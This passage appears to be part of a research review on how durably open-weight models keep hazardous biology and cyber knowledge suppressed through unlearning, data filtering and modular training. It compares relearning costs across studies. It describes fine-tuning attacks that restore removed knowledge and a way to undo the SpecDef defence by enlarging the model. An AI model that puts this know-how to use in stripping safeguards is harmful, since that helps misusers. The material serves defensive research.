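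Direct evidence that knowledge survives unlearning in a larger model comes from the retraining test by Deeb and Roger, who also give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If unlearning really removed that fact, the weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned and then unlearned 1949. Formally, the weights after unlearning, $U(\theta)$, should share no information with the answer, $Y$:

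$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0.$$

RMU's objective only requires the activations at one layer to move towards a target, which training can achieve without changing the parts of the model that store its facts.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* gives a more detailed explanation, based on tracking Llama 3.1 8B through unlearning and relearning. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations, and unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

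A simplified model of training leads to the same pattern. If the activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along direction $k$, the share of the unlearning that an attacker reverses in $T$ steps is approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. Ordinary unlearning puts most of its changes where an attacker can reverse them fastest. The derivation assumes that training changes the activations in a roughly linear way and that the attacker's text has the same dominant directions as the forgotten text, so it explains the pattern better than it predicts a particular step count.

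### A limit on slowing the attacker down

If an attacker can always undo the change, a defender might still make each step of training less effective. Rosati and colleagues worked out how much protection this can give. They begin with a standard result about gradient descent, the basic procedure behind fine-tuning, in which the number of steps grows as

$$\left(\frac{L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert}{\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

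Here $\theta_0$ is the published weights, $\theta_*$ is the weights the attacker is looking for, $\epsilon$ is the required precision and $L$ describes how sharply the error can curve as the weights change. A defender could try to increase the distance between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_*$, but pretrained models start close to good solutions for many tasks, and methods for doing this have worked badly. Trapping the attacker in a poor solution is also unpromising, since such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find. The remaining option is to raise the curvature, $L$, so that training has to take smaller steps to remain stable. If $L$ is high enough, the steps become too small to have any effect.

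Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. It increases how strongly some of the model's weight matrices can amplify their inputs, then compensates so that the model gives the same answers as before. Applying it to the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model took under 15 seconds, and benchmark scores changed by at most about one point on the models they checked. When they added a strong version to the ELM model from the re-test, all five attackers' training runs collapsed before the model recovered the knowledge. Three training methods that take curvature into account also failed against SpecDef's stronger settings.

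But an attacker who understands the defence can remove its effect. Let $M$ be the largest amplification factor among the defended model's weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by training a model roughly $k$ times as large. If ordinary training works again once the factor is down to some level $m$, the attacker needs

$$k = \frac{\ln M}{\ln m}.$$

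The defender can square $M$ almost for free, and this only doubles the attacker's cost.

In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, every layer was defended at three strengths, each ten times the previous one. Undoing the defence took about 4, 6 and 10 times as many parameters, respectively. This rises faster than the formula predicts, probably because amplification compounds from layer to layer when all of them are altered. Even at the highest strength, each training step took only 7.5 seconds, up from 2.7. Making an 8-billion-parameter model ten times as large would raise the cost of an attack from 25 cents to about $2.50.

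A second theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef to any defence that can slow training without limit while keeping the model's outputs the same. Any such defence has to work through the weight matrices, so it is open to the same kind of attack. The theorem assumes that the model's inputs are bounded and that its other components, such as attention and normalisation, can't amplify signals without limit. Rosati and colleagues argue that standard architectures meet these conditions, with some further technical assumptions for the deeper ones.

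The theorems don't rule out every kind of protection. They assume a skilled attacker, so slowing training may still prevent people from removing a safeguard by accident or deter those who can only run standard software. They also don't cover defences that control who can run or modify the model, such as encryption or checks built into the hardware, which Rosati and colleagues suggest as future directions. And an attacker who restores the model's normal speed of learning still has to teach it anything it never knew.

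SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is a more immediate drawback for open-weight developers. Someone trying to adapt the model to a minority language would face the same obstacle as someone trying to restore its knowledge of pathogens.

### Unlearning along minor directions

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, published in May 2026, uses its finding about dominant directions to design a defence called Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). MCU ignores the dominant directions when calculating what to change, which pushes the unlearning into directions that are slower to restore. Developers can add it to existing methods, including RMU and MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers point away from their original direction. They can also combine it with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out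 of the weight updates.

The main tests used Deeb and Roger's retraining attack. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a version of WMDP-Bio with overlapping questions removed:

| Method | General knowledge | Score before attack | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
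| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The best combination scores close to guessing after the attack and keeps nearly all of the model's general knowledge, which neither RMU nor TAR managed in the tests above. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU lowered the score after the attack by only about one point for plain RMU and about three points for MLP Breaking with CIR. On the cybersecurity questions, adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR lowered the score more, from 37% to 32%. The paper reports that MCU also reduced recovery on two other models of similar size, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

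MCU needs careful tuning because its protection depends on how many dominant directions it is set to ignore. When it ignored two, the biology score after the attack was 37%, higher than without MCU. With four or more, the score stayed between 24% and 26%.

This attack is weak evidence about relearning cost, because its training data contains none of the facts in the final test. A real attacker could include those facts and reteach them to the model. The paper argues that even unlimited training on related text would not reliably restore the minor directions, because they hold details specific to each piece of text. If that is right, the protection depends on the attacker lacking text that contains those details, and not only on slowing training. The main results don't include the number of steps or tokens at which the best combination fails, so they can't yet be compared with the 66 to 126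 steps that broke TAR.

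## What does it cost when the dangerous data was never in the training set?

Teaching a model a subject absent from its training data has cost more than undoing unlearning in every direct comparison so far. Estimates range from about five times as much to more than ten times, and the best-known figure comes from a test that wasn't designed to measure the cost of full recovery.

### Filtering 550 billion tokens

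O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens from the web, then on 50 billion from a richer mixture, about half of it academic text, instructions and practice questions. They filtered both parts.

The first stage of their filter checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model picked these terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology, choosing ones that rarely appear in ordinary writing. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the rest and rejected those that looked hazardous.

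The stricter version skips the classifier and discards everything the keyword list flags. On a set of labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. This version removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the final mixture, probably including a lot of harmless text. Using the classifier on the final mixture reduced the share removed from it to about 5%. Building and running the full two-stage filter took about 260 exaFLOPs, or 0.83% of the compute needed to train one model.

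The table shows how the models scored before any attack. Guessing gives 25% on the three biology tests.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Classifier on final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, without questions answerable from the options alone | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
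| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the test scored each answer separately, the strictly filtered model did no better than guessing. On the stricter multiple-choice version, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. General performance hardly changed.

A filtered model could score badly just because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further on nearly 99,000 general multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

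The unfiltered model was also weak in biology. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scores 72% on the full benchmark. An attacker who raised a filtered model to the level of its unfiltered counterpart would still have a weak biology assistant.

### What 10,000 steps means

O'Brien and colleagues' attack ran for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* treats this as a lower bound on the training needed for recovery, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as the amount needed. O'Brien and colleagues' paper supports the essay's reading. Their run ended after two passes through a fixed collection of text, rather than at a set score. They also list the 10,000 steps in a comparison with attacks from ten earlier papers, and explain that the comparison gives the length of each run, not the training a successful attack needed. They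 set no recovery criterion and name no step at which a filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one.

However, the bound holds only for the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and they say that others would probably work better. The bound also gives little information about partial recovery, which could come much earlier and might be enough for some purposes.

One result does suggest that the knowledge was missing rather than hidden. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on text unrelated to biology, the models' scores on the biology tests didn't change. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, and training on ordinary web text had also restored the suppressed knowledge in models treated with RMU.

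The attack's 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the number used in pretraining. If the discarded documents were of average length, the strict filter removed some 47 billion tokens, and the attack put back less than 1% of that. Training one of these models from scratch took about 15,600 chip-hours, or $62,000 at $4 an hour. The true cost of relearning could therefore be anywhere from slightly more than the cost of the test to a thousand times as much, beyond which an attacker would do better to train a new model from scratch.

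### Fifty dollars or two hundred

Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of the 10,000-step run at $50, while the essay puts it at about $200. Both figures evidently come from one sentence by O'Brien and colleagues, who report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours.

Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for all four fine-tuning runs. They estimate close to ten chip-hours for one run that adjusts every weight, at $5 an hour. The essay doesn't include its calculation, but 34 chip-hours at $5 or $6 each would cost $170 to $204. Its figure seems either to cover all four runs together or to be based on 17 hours for each one.

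Counting operations helps to decide between them. Fine-tuning 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 for this kind of work, 989 trillion operations a second. If each run took a quarter of the 34 chip-hours, or 8.5, the chips were working at

$$\frac{12.6 \times 10^{18}}{8.5 \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 42\%$$

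of their peak, which is normal for training. If each run took all 34, they were working at about 10%, which would be unusually poor. O'Brien and colleagues reached 56% in pretraining. About $50 is therefore the better estimate for one run.

### A re-test with a different answer

Rosati and colleagues included the strictly filtered model in their re-test of safeguards, with the same 60% recovery criterion. The table compares it with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using the two attackers that changed the weights most per step. The other attackers made changes too small to train this family of models effectively.

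| Model | Score before attack | Strongest attacker | Second-strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 41% | 62% after 126 steps | 48% after 510 steps |
| TAR | 29% | 62% after 66 steps | 64% after 66 steps |
| RMU | 26% | 65% after 23 steps | 63% after 30 steps |
| No safeguard | 48% | 61% after 10 steps | 63% after 20 steps |

Against the strongest attacker, the filtered model lasted about twice as long as TAR and five times as long as RMU. At the batch size Rosati and colleagues used, 126 steps cover fewer than 800 questions and cost well under a dollar.

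The two tests measured different things, so this result doesn't refute the 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on scientific prose and scored them on the stricter versions of the benchmark. Rosati and colleagues trained theirs on some of the benchmark's own questions and tested them on the others. After that training, the filtered model scored 62%, nine points more than an otherwise identical unfiltered model scored without it, so recovering what the filter removed can't explain all of its gain.

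Some of the rise probably came from learning how this benchmark's questions work. Three other models could each answer the same 32% of them without seeing the question. The earlier check with 99,000 practice questions doesn't rule this out, because O'Brien and colleagues scored it on a version of the benchmark that leaves those questions out.

An attacker gains little from a model that has only become better at a benchmark, so 126 steps probably understates the training needed to restore useful knowledge. But the result shows how much the reported durability of a filtered model depends on the attack and the test. Rosati and colleagues' table has no row for the unfiltered twin. Attacking both models the same way and scoring them on the stricter questions would show how much of the rise came from practice at the benchmark.

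### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, confines knowledge of a subject to reserved parameters that the developer later deletes. When a classifier is confident that a text is ordinary, the training program switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text that the classifier can't confidently label trains the whole network.

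Once the reserved parameters begin to specialise in a subject, they take most of the changes even from unlabelled text on it, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring which parameters each kind of text changed most. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Filtering became much less effective when even a few Spanish stories went unfiltered. Selective gradient masking declined more slowly, but it did somewhat worse than filtering on the English stories.

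For a more realistic test, they trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and suppressed biology. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on the full dataset.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment articles | 92 million |
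| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

These figures are measurements of the training needed to recover the capability, rather than lower bounds. The filtered model needed about seven times as much as the RMU model. But at this model size, training on 92 million tokens takes only about 0.14 exaFLOPs, which costs less than 50 cents.

The broader filter threw out several neighbouring fields but raised the relearning cost by only 8%, so discarding related knowledge did little to slow the attacker in this experiment. Selective gradient masking matched the broader filter without discarding the neighbouring fields, but needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. For a large model, that would be much more compute than the 0.83% O'Brien and colleagues spent on filtering.

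### One training run, several models

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once in July 2026. Each layer of their network has a large core and a small module for each sensitive subject. Text on virology passes through both the core and the virology module. Training on that text always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in their main experiment). During training on ordinary text, a random module is occasionally switched on so that the core learns to work with or without it.

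A score of 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts text on it as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. In a trial on children's stories, a modular model with its alien-encounters module on and its deadlines module off scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters and 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A model trained on filtered data scored 0.99 and 0.65.

The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. Each module trained on about 40 million tokens of text from its subject. With accurate labels, the modular models matched the filtered ones. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, the modular model scored 0.60 on the suppressed subjects and the filtered model scored 0.85. The filtered model scored higher because its training data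 included unlabelled text on those subjects.

They then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each suppressed subject and kept the best result. The modular models resisted about as well as the filtered ones, while fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method called MaxEnt. But the attack was very small, using about an eightieth as much text as the module had learned from. A single pass over that much text costs less than a cent at this model size. The result shows that a few examples don't bring the knowledge back, but not how much full recovery would cost.

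Their model-branching comparison comes closer to measuring that. The developer trains a base model on filtered data and then fine-tunes a separate version on each sensitive subject, so the developer is the one doing the relearning. The branched models did about as well on the sensitive subjects as models that had seen the sensitive text throughout pretraining, although each subject had only about 40 million tokens of it. An attacker with the same text and enough skill could presumably do the same.

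With modules, a single training run yields both the public model and the full one for vetted users. Roland and colleagues produced five versions in one run, whereas filtering needed five runs. Four modules can be combined in sixteen ways, and switching on all four didn't reduce the model's performance on any one subject. Branching also produces several versions, but its cheaper variant uses small add-ons, and models with several of them generally performed worse.

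Modules could also make relearning cost easier to measure, because the complete model could serve as the unfiltered twin and save the developer a second pretraining run. The developer would have to keep the deleted modules secret, though, because Roland and colleagues found that turning a module back on restores normal performance on its subject without any training. In their 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49 million parameters, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. Anyone who obtained that file could undo the safeguard with very little compute. It is also unclear how well the separation survives the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot; Roland and colleagues did not test this.

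### Viruses left out of a genome model

Evo 2 is a model trained to predict DNA sequences from species across the tree of life. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from the training data to make the published model less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on genomes of viruses that infect humans. They held out twelve viral genomes for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, which the developers had not excluded from the training data.

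The models were compared on perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random scores 4. On the twelve unseen genomes, the original model scored 3.83, the control 3.73 and the model fine-tuned on human viruses 3.55. The difference between the control and the fine-tuned model was not statistically significant. The fine-tuned model reached 2.16 on the genomes it had trained on, so much of what it learned about them did not carry over to new viruses.

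A second test measured how well the models could identify mutations in a coronavirus protein that help the virus evade antibodies. None of the models' training data included that virus. Given one mutation that helps and one that doesn't, the fine-tuned model ranked them correctly 59% of the time. The original model and the control did no better than chance, which is 50%, while a specialised tool scored 80%. The fine-tuning had restored some ability to generalise, but an attacker interested in this task would do better with the specialised tool.

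As Maiwald and colleagues point out, no version of Evo 2 was trained on unfiltered data, so nobody can say how much of the lost ability 59% represents. The experiment may also understate what an attacker could achieve. To save memory, Black and colleagues shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have damaged the model. They tested only whether it could predict properties of viruses, not whether it could generate new sequences.

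*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found faster recovery. Within 50 steps of fine-tuning, Evo 2 predicted the DNA of a species left out of the fine-tuning data as accurately as harmless DNA. That took 0.72 hours on an H100, or about $3. The result shows that the gap the filter left in sequence prediction can be cheap to close, but it doesn't show that the model recovered the ability to design a virus. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, the policy institute GovAI takes both studies as evidence that filtering slows or deters misuse rather than blocking it.

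### Which capabilities can a filter reach?

Filtering works best when only a small, recognisable set of documents teaches the dangerous capability. Specialised virology comes close to this, because few web pages discuss it, those pages use distinctive terms, and a model can't infer most of the facts from other text.

Even when the dangerous data was never in the training set, a model can learn something about it from the rest of the data. The filtered model that scored 0.65 on stories about deadlines had never been trained on one, but it had learned from other stories most of what it needed to predict them. Black and colleagues mention a related worry about biology, that a capable model could infer the missing viruses from their relatives. In the protein study, filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of protein stability, perhaps because a model can learn more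 about stability from other proteins.

Tendencies are harder to filter out than facts. O'Brien and colleagues compared two existing models of 1.7 billion parameters, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, and it was much easier to mislead with a few examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance only requires a certain style.

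Skills such as coding raise a different problem, because finding a flaw in a program to exploit it takes much of the same ability as finding it to fix it. To remove that ability, a filter would have to remove much of the code and technical discussion that makes the model useful to programmers. If the filter removed only texts about hacking, the model would still learn to read, write and test software, and might need little further training to use those skills in an attack.

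No published relearning test seems to have measured this directly. Roland and colleagues come closest with their cybersecurity and Lisp modules. But the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and the core model still trained on a lot of general code, so removing the module takes away some specialised knowledge and leaves the programming ability in place. Lisp stood in for a company's private code, which is easy to separate because it looks unlike everything else. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a desirable one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method.

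A relearning cost measured for biology is not a valid estimate for cybersecurity, even with the same model and filter. The attacker has to replace missing text in biology, but the published model may already have most of the cybersecurity skill, and the remaining cost may be closer to that of undoing refusal training.

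## Does relearning cost rise or fall with model size?

In the most detailed measurements so far, restoring filtered-out knowledge took 30 to 80 times as much compute in a 3-billion-parameter model as in a 150-million-parameter one. Restoring it in the larger model still cost less than $80. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify publishing weights. Whether that argument gets stronger for larger models depends on how quickly the relearning cost grows.

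### What changes as a model grows

Since relearning takes about $6ND$ operations, a model with twice as many parameters ($N$) uses twice as much compute on each training token. The larger model needs less compute overall only if it relearns from less than half as many tokens ($D$).

Larger models learn more from each token, which reduces $D$, but they lose more when a developer filters their training data, which increases $D$. Roland and colleagues speculate that small models lose little because they mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn the details of each subject, which they can't get from text about other subjects.

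The scaling exponent $k$ combines these effects. If relearning cost scales as $N^k$, the number of tokens needed scales as $N^{k-1}$. When $k$ is 1, models of every size need the same number of tokens, and when $k$ is above 1, larger models need more. When $k$ is between 0 and 1, larger models need fewer tokens, but their relearning cost is still higher. Relearning cost falls with model size only when $k$ is negative.

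### Five sizes of protein model

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Security Institute, published their protein study in October 2026. They used the ESM-2 architecture, in which a protein is represented as a string of amino acids and the model learns to predict hidden ones. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens.

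At each size, the researchers trained one model on all the data and others on filtered versions. Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences). The next two extended this to viruses that infect any eukaryote (0.26%) and to all viruses (0.88%). The broadest also removed other organisms' proteins that closely resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.8%. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained only the unfiltered model and the two most heavily filtered ones.

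They then trained the filtered models on viral proteins until these matched their unfiltered counterparts. The table shows the results for the broadest filter. Extra error is the average increase in prediction error on viral proteins before relearning, measured in nats. The token counts and shares follow from the published compute figures.

| Parameters | Extra error (nats) | Compute to recover (exaFLOPs) | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining | Cost |
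|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | under 0.04 | under 131 million | under 0.05% | under $1 |
| 35 million | 0.02 | under 0.04 | under 131 million | under 0.05% | under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | 0.29–0.44 | 262–393 million | 0.08–0.12% | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 |

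Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models did improve more with each training step, but they also had more performance to recover, because filtering had kept them from most of the benefit of being larger. On predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, models trained without any viral data gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as unfiltered models did, compared with 99% as much on non-viral proteins.

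### How steep is the rise?

The exponent between two sizes is

$$k = \frac{\ln(C_2/C_1)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the relearning costs at sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$. Each cost is an interval, so the exponent is too. From 150 million to 650 million parameters, the cost rose 9 to 16 times for a 4.3-fold increase in size, which gives an exponent of about 1.5 to 1.9. From 650 million to 3 billion, it rose 3 to 6 times for a 4.6-fold increase, or about 0.7 to 1.2. Over the whole range the exponent is about 1.2 to 1.5.

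Maiwald and colleagues conclude that larger models need more tokens to recover. That is clear between 150 million and 650 million parameters, where the number of tokens at least doubled. It is not clear between 650 million and 3 billion, because the interval for the largest model extends both above and below the interval for the smaller one. The largest model may have needed more tokens, fewer, or the same number. (A constant number of tokens would give an exponent of about 0.9 here, slightly below 1, because part of the work on each token grows more slowly than the parameter count.)

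The results on the mutation test are somewhat different. Recovery took 0.6 to 1.2 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters and 4.8 to 7.1 at 3 billion, so compute grew as model size to the power of about 0.9 to 1.6. The largest model did need more tokens on this test.

These ranges reflect only the gaps between checkpoints. Maiwald and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and filter, so nobody knows how much the costs would vary with a different random seed. At 3 billion parameters, they tested the model's predictions of viral proteins at only four checkpoints, compared with ten at the other sizes. The apparent slowdown at the largest size rests on one training run with few measurements, so treating it as a trend would be risky.

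The largest models may also have been undertrained. They were trained on the same number of tokens as the smallest, and for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2 models. At 650 million parameters, the extra error from the broadest filter rose throughout pretraining, from 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.147 at the end (measured on different test proteins from those in the table). Longer training would probably have increased the extra error at 3 billion parameters too, and might have made recovery take more training.

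The compute needed to relearn also depends on the type of virus. The table gives figures for viruses that infect bacteria and for unclassified viruses, on which performance recovered most slowly. The 650-million-parameter model needed 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs to recover its performance on listed pathogens of concern, and 0.6 exaFLOPs or less for influenza A and other viruses that infect humans. An attacker interested in human disease would therefore need less compute than the table shows.

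This result also complicates the explanation that larger gaps are harder to close. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the 650-million-parameter model's training data, viruses that infect humans accounted for about four-fifths of the damage, yet performance on them was among the first to return. Retroviruses make up much of that group, and their proteins may be similar enough to one another for a model to learn them quickly. The variety of the missing data could matter as much as the size of the gap.

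### Filtering individual tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied text models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove the models' medical knowledge while keeping their knowledge of biology.

Filtering whole documents is a crude way to remove medical content. Only about 23% of the documents in the training data contained no medical tokens, and about half of the tokens in a document the filter rejected were not medical.

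Rathi and Radford instead trained a small classifier to label each token using the text on both sides. In one version, the model can read the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The other version, called token removal, also replaces them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the model's biology ability less than document filtering did.

The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford asked the token-removal model how to tell a cold from Covid, and its answer was that a cold is characterised by "a lack of heat".

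Their best-known result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text for the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal. They calculated that an unfiltered model would need 1/7,000 of the compute used to train the filtered model to predict medical text equally well. Pretraining a model of that size took roughly 400 exaFLOPs, assuming about 20 tokens per parameter, so an unfiltered model would have needed about 0.06 exaFLOPs. The slowdown for document filtering was about 30-fold, and both slowdowns grew with model size.

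The slowdown measures how much medical ability the filter removed, not how much compute it takes to restore it. An attacker doesn't need 7,000 times the pretraining compute, because the filtered model already knows English and a lot of biology, and the attacker can train it directly on the missing medical text.

Rathi and Radford measured the relearning cost separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched its unfiltered twin. They compared the filtered models with one treated with the unlearning method RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the results were:

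| Method | Tokens to recover, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering, medical text still readable | 3 times |
| Token removal | 13 times |

A model's weakness before an attack is a poor guide to how long the attack will take. Token removal caused more than 200 times as much slowdown as document filtering, but its relearning cost was only about nine times as high. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model's error on medical text was about three times that of the token-removal model, but it recovered from the fewest tokens.

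The advantage of document filtering over RMU was also much smaller here than in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, where the filtered model needed about seven times as much text. The medical passages left in other documents may have helped the model recover, but the experiments also differed in training data and model size.

### A falling share can still be a rising cost

In Rathi and Radford's study, relearning compute fell as a fraction of pretraining compute as models grew. In the protein study, this fraction rose with model size, which Maiwald and colleagues describe as contrary to the earlier finding. The two studies increased their pretraining budgets in different ways, which could explain the disagreement.

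Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more tokens, as developers do when they want the best performance from a fixed amount of compute. Pretraining compute then grows as $N^2$, since there are more parameters and more tokens. Maiwald and colleagues used the same number of tokens at every size, so their pretraining compute grew only in proportion to $N$. The share needed for relearning therefore changes as

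$$\frac{N^k}{N^2} = N^{k-2} \quad \text{(tokens scaled with size)}, \qquad \frac{N^k}{N} = N^{k-1} \quad \text{(tokens fixed)}.$$

Any exponent between 1 and 2 makes the share fall in Rathi and Radford's setup but rise in Maiwald and colleagues' setup. The protein models' overall exponent of 1.2 to 1.5 is in that range.

Relearning compute can fall sharply as a share of pretraining compute while rising in absolute terms. Rathi and Radford's largest model has about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest, and pretraining it took almost 900 times as much compute. Over that range, relearning compute could have risen several hundredfold and still become a smaller share. Their result implies that relearning compute scales with parameter count with an exponent below 2, but it doesn't show that larger models take less compute to restore.

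The two studies could still have different exponents, because proteins and medical text differ in how much a model can infer from related material. The number of pretraining tokens also affects relearning directly, because a twin that has trained longer is harder to match. Training models of the same kind under both token budgets and measuring their relearning costs would give a cleaner comparison.

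The share fell more steeply for RMU than for any of the filtered models, so unlearning became weaker relative to filtering as models grew. This fits the evidence that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the weights. A larger unlearned model learns faster and may have little missing knowledge to replace. A comparison on small models could therefore understate filtering's advantage over unlearning in large ones.

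### The target also moves

Both studies counted the capability as restored when the filtered model matched an unfiltered model of the same size. Larger unfiltered models perform better, so the larger filtered models had to reach a higher level. This accounts for some of the increase in relearning cost.

The relearning cost of reaching a fixed score could change differently with model size. In the protein study, the larger filtered models started with lower error on viral proteins than the smaller ones and improved more per step, so they should need fewer tokens to reach any given score. They would also need less compute if the number of tokens fell faster with model size than the compute per token rose. A large enough filtered model might reach the chosen score using only what it learned from the data left after filtering, which would make its relearning cost zero.

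Relearning cost could therefore rise with model size under one recovery criterion and fall under another, even for the same set of models. Neither study calculates the cost of reaching the same performance level at different model sizes.

### The same small attack on larger models

Roland and colleagues trained text models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data with model size from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. On the suppressed subjects, larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, both when the data was filtered and when the knowledge was put in removable modules. The larger models remained further behind after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each suppressed subject.

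However, the amount of text used in the attack stayed the same while the models and their training data grew. Each suppressed subject made up about 0.25% of the unfiltered data. At 50 million parameters, the attacker therefore had about a fifth as much text on a subject as the unfiltered model had seen, and at 5 billion, about a five-hundredth as much. Because the attack was a shrinking fraction of the training data, Roland and colleagues expected its effect to weaken.

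The result supports the idea that larger models lose more through filtering and close less of the gap with a given amount of text. It doesn't give a scaling exponent, because Roland and colleagues did not measure how many tokens each model would need to catch up. They also trained only one run of each method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

### The distance to today's largest models

The largest model for which these studies measured the cost of full recovery from filtering is a protein model with 3 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues attacked filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters, but they tested only that size, so their results can't show a trend. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about 40 times as large as the protein model, and a model with 300 billion parameters would be 100 times as large. For a model 100 times as large, a difference of 0.5 in the exponent changes the predicted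 cost tenfold.

Parameter count may also be a less useful measure at that scale. The models in these three studies use nearly all their parameters for every token, apart from the modules that Roland and colleagues switch on and off. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a model can have many more parameters without a matching increase in training compute per token.

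Maiwald and colleagues think relearning cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle in much larger models. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the benefit of filtering eventually reverses, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from a few passages the filter missed, or from examples in a prompt. In their tests on models of up to 521 million parameters, even a small increase in labelling errors made a good filter much less effective. They call for experiments on models larger than 7 billion parameters, which would help show whether better learning from text the filter missed eventually outweighs the growing gap that filtering creates.

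## When is compute not the main cost?

Compute is the main cost only when the attacker already has the training data and the skill to use it, and has no easier way to get the same help. One attack on the filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about $50 of computing, and full recovery may cost more. A real attacker would have no reason to pay either amount, because Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size, is free to download and scores much higher on WMDP-Bio.

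### The cheapest route

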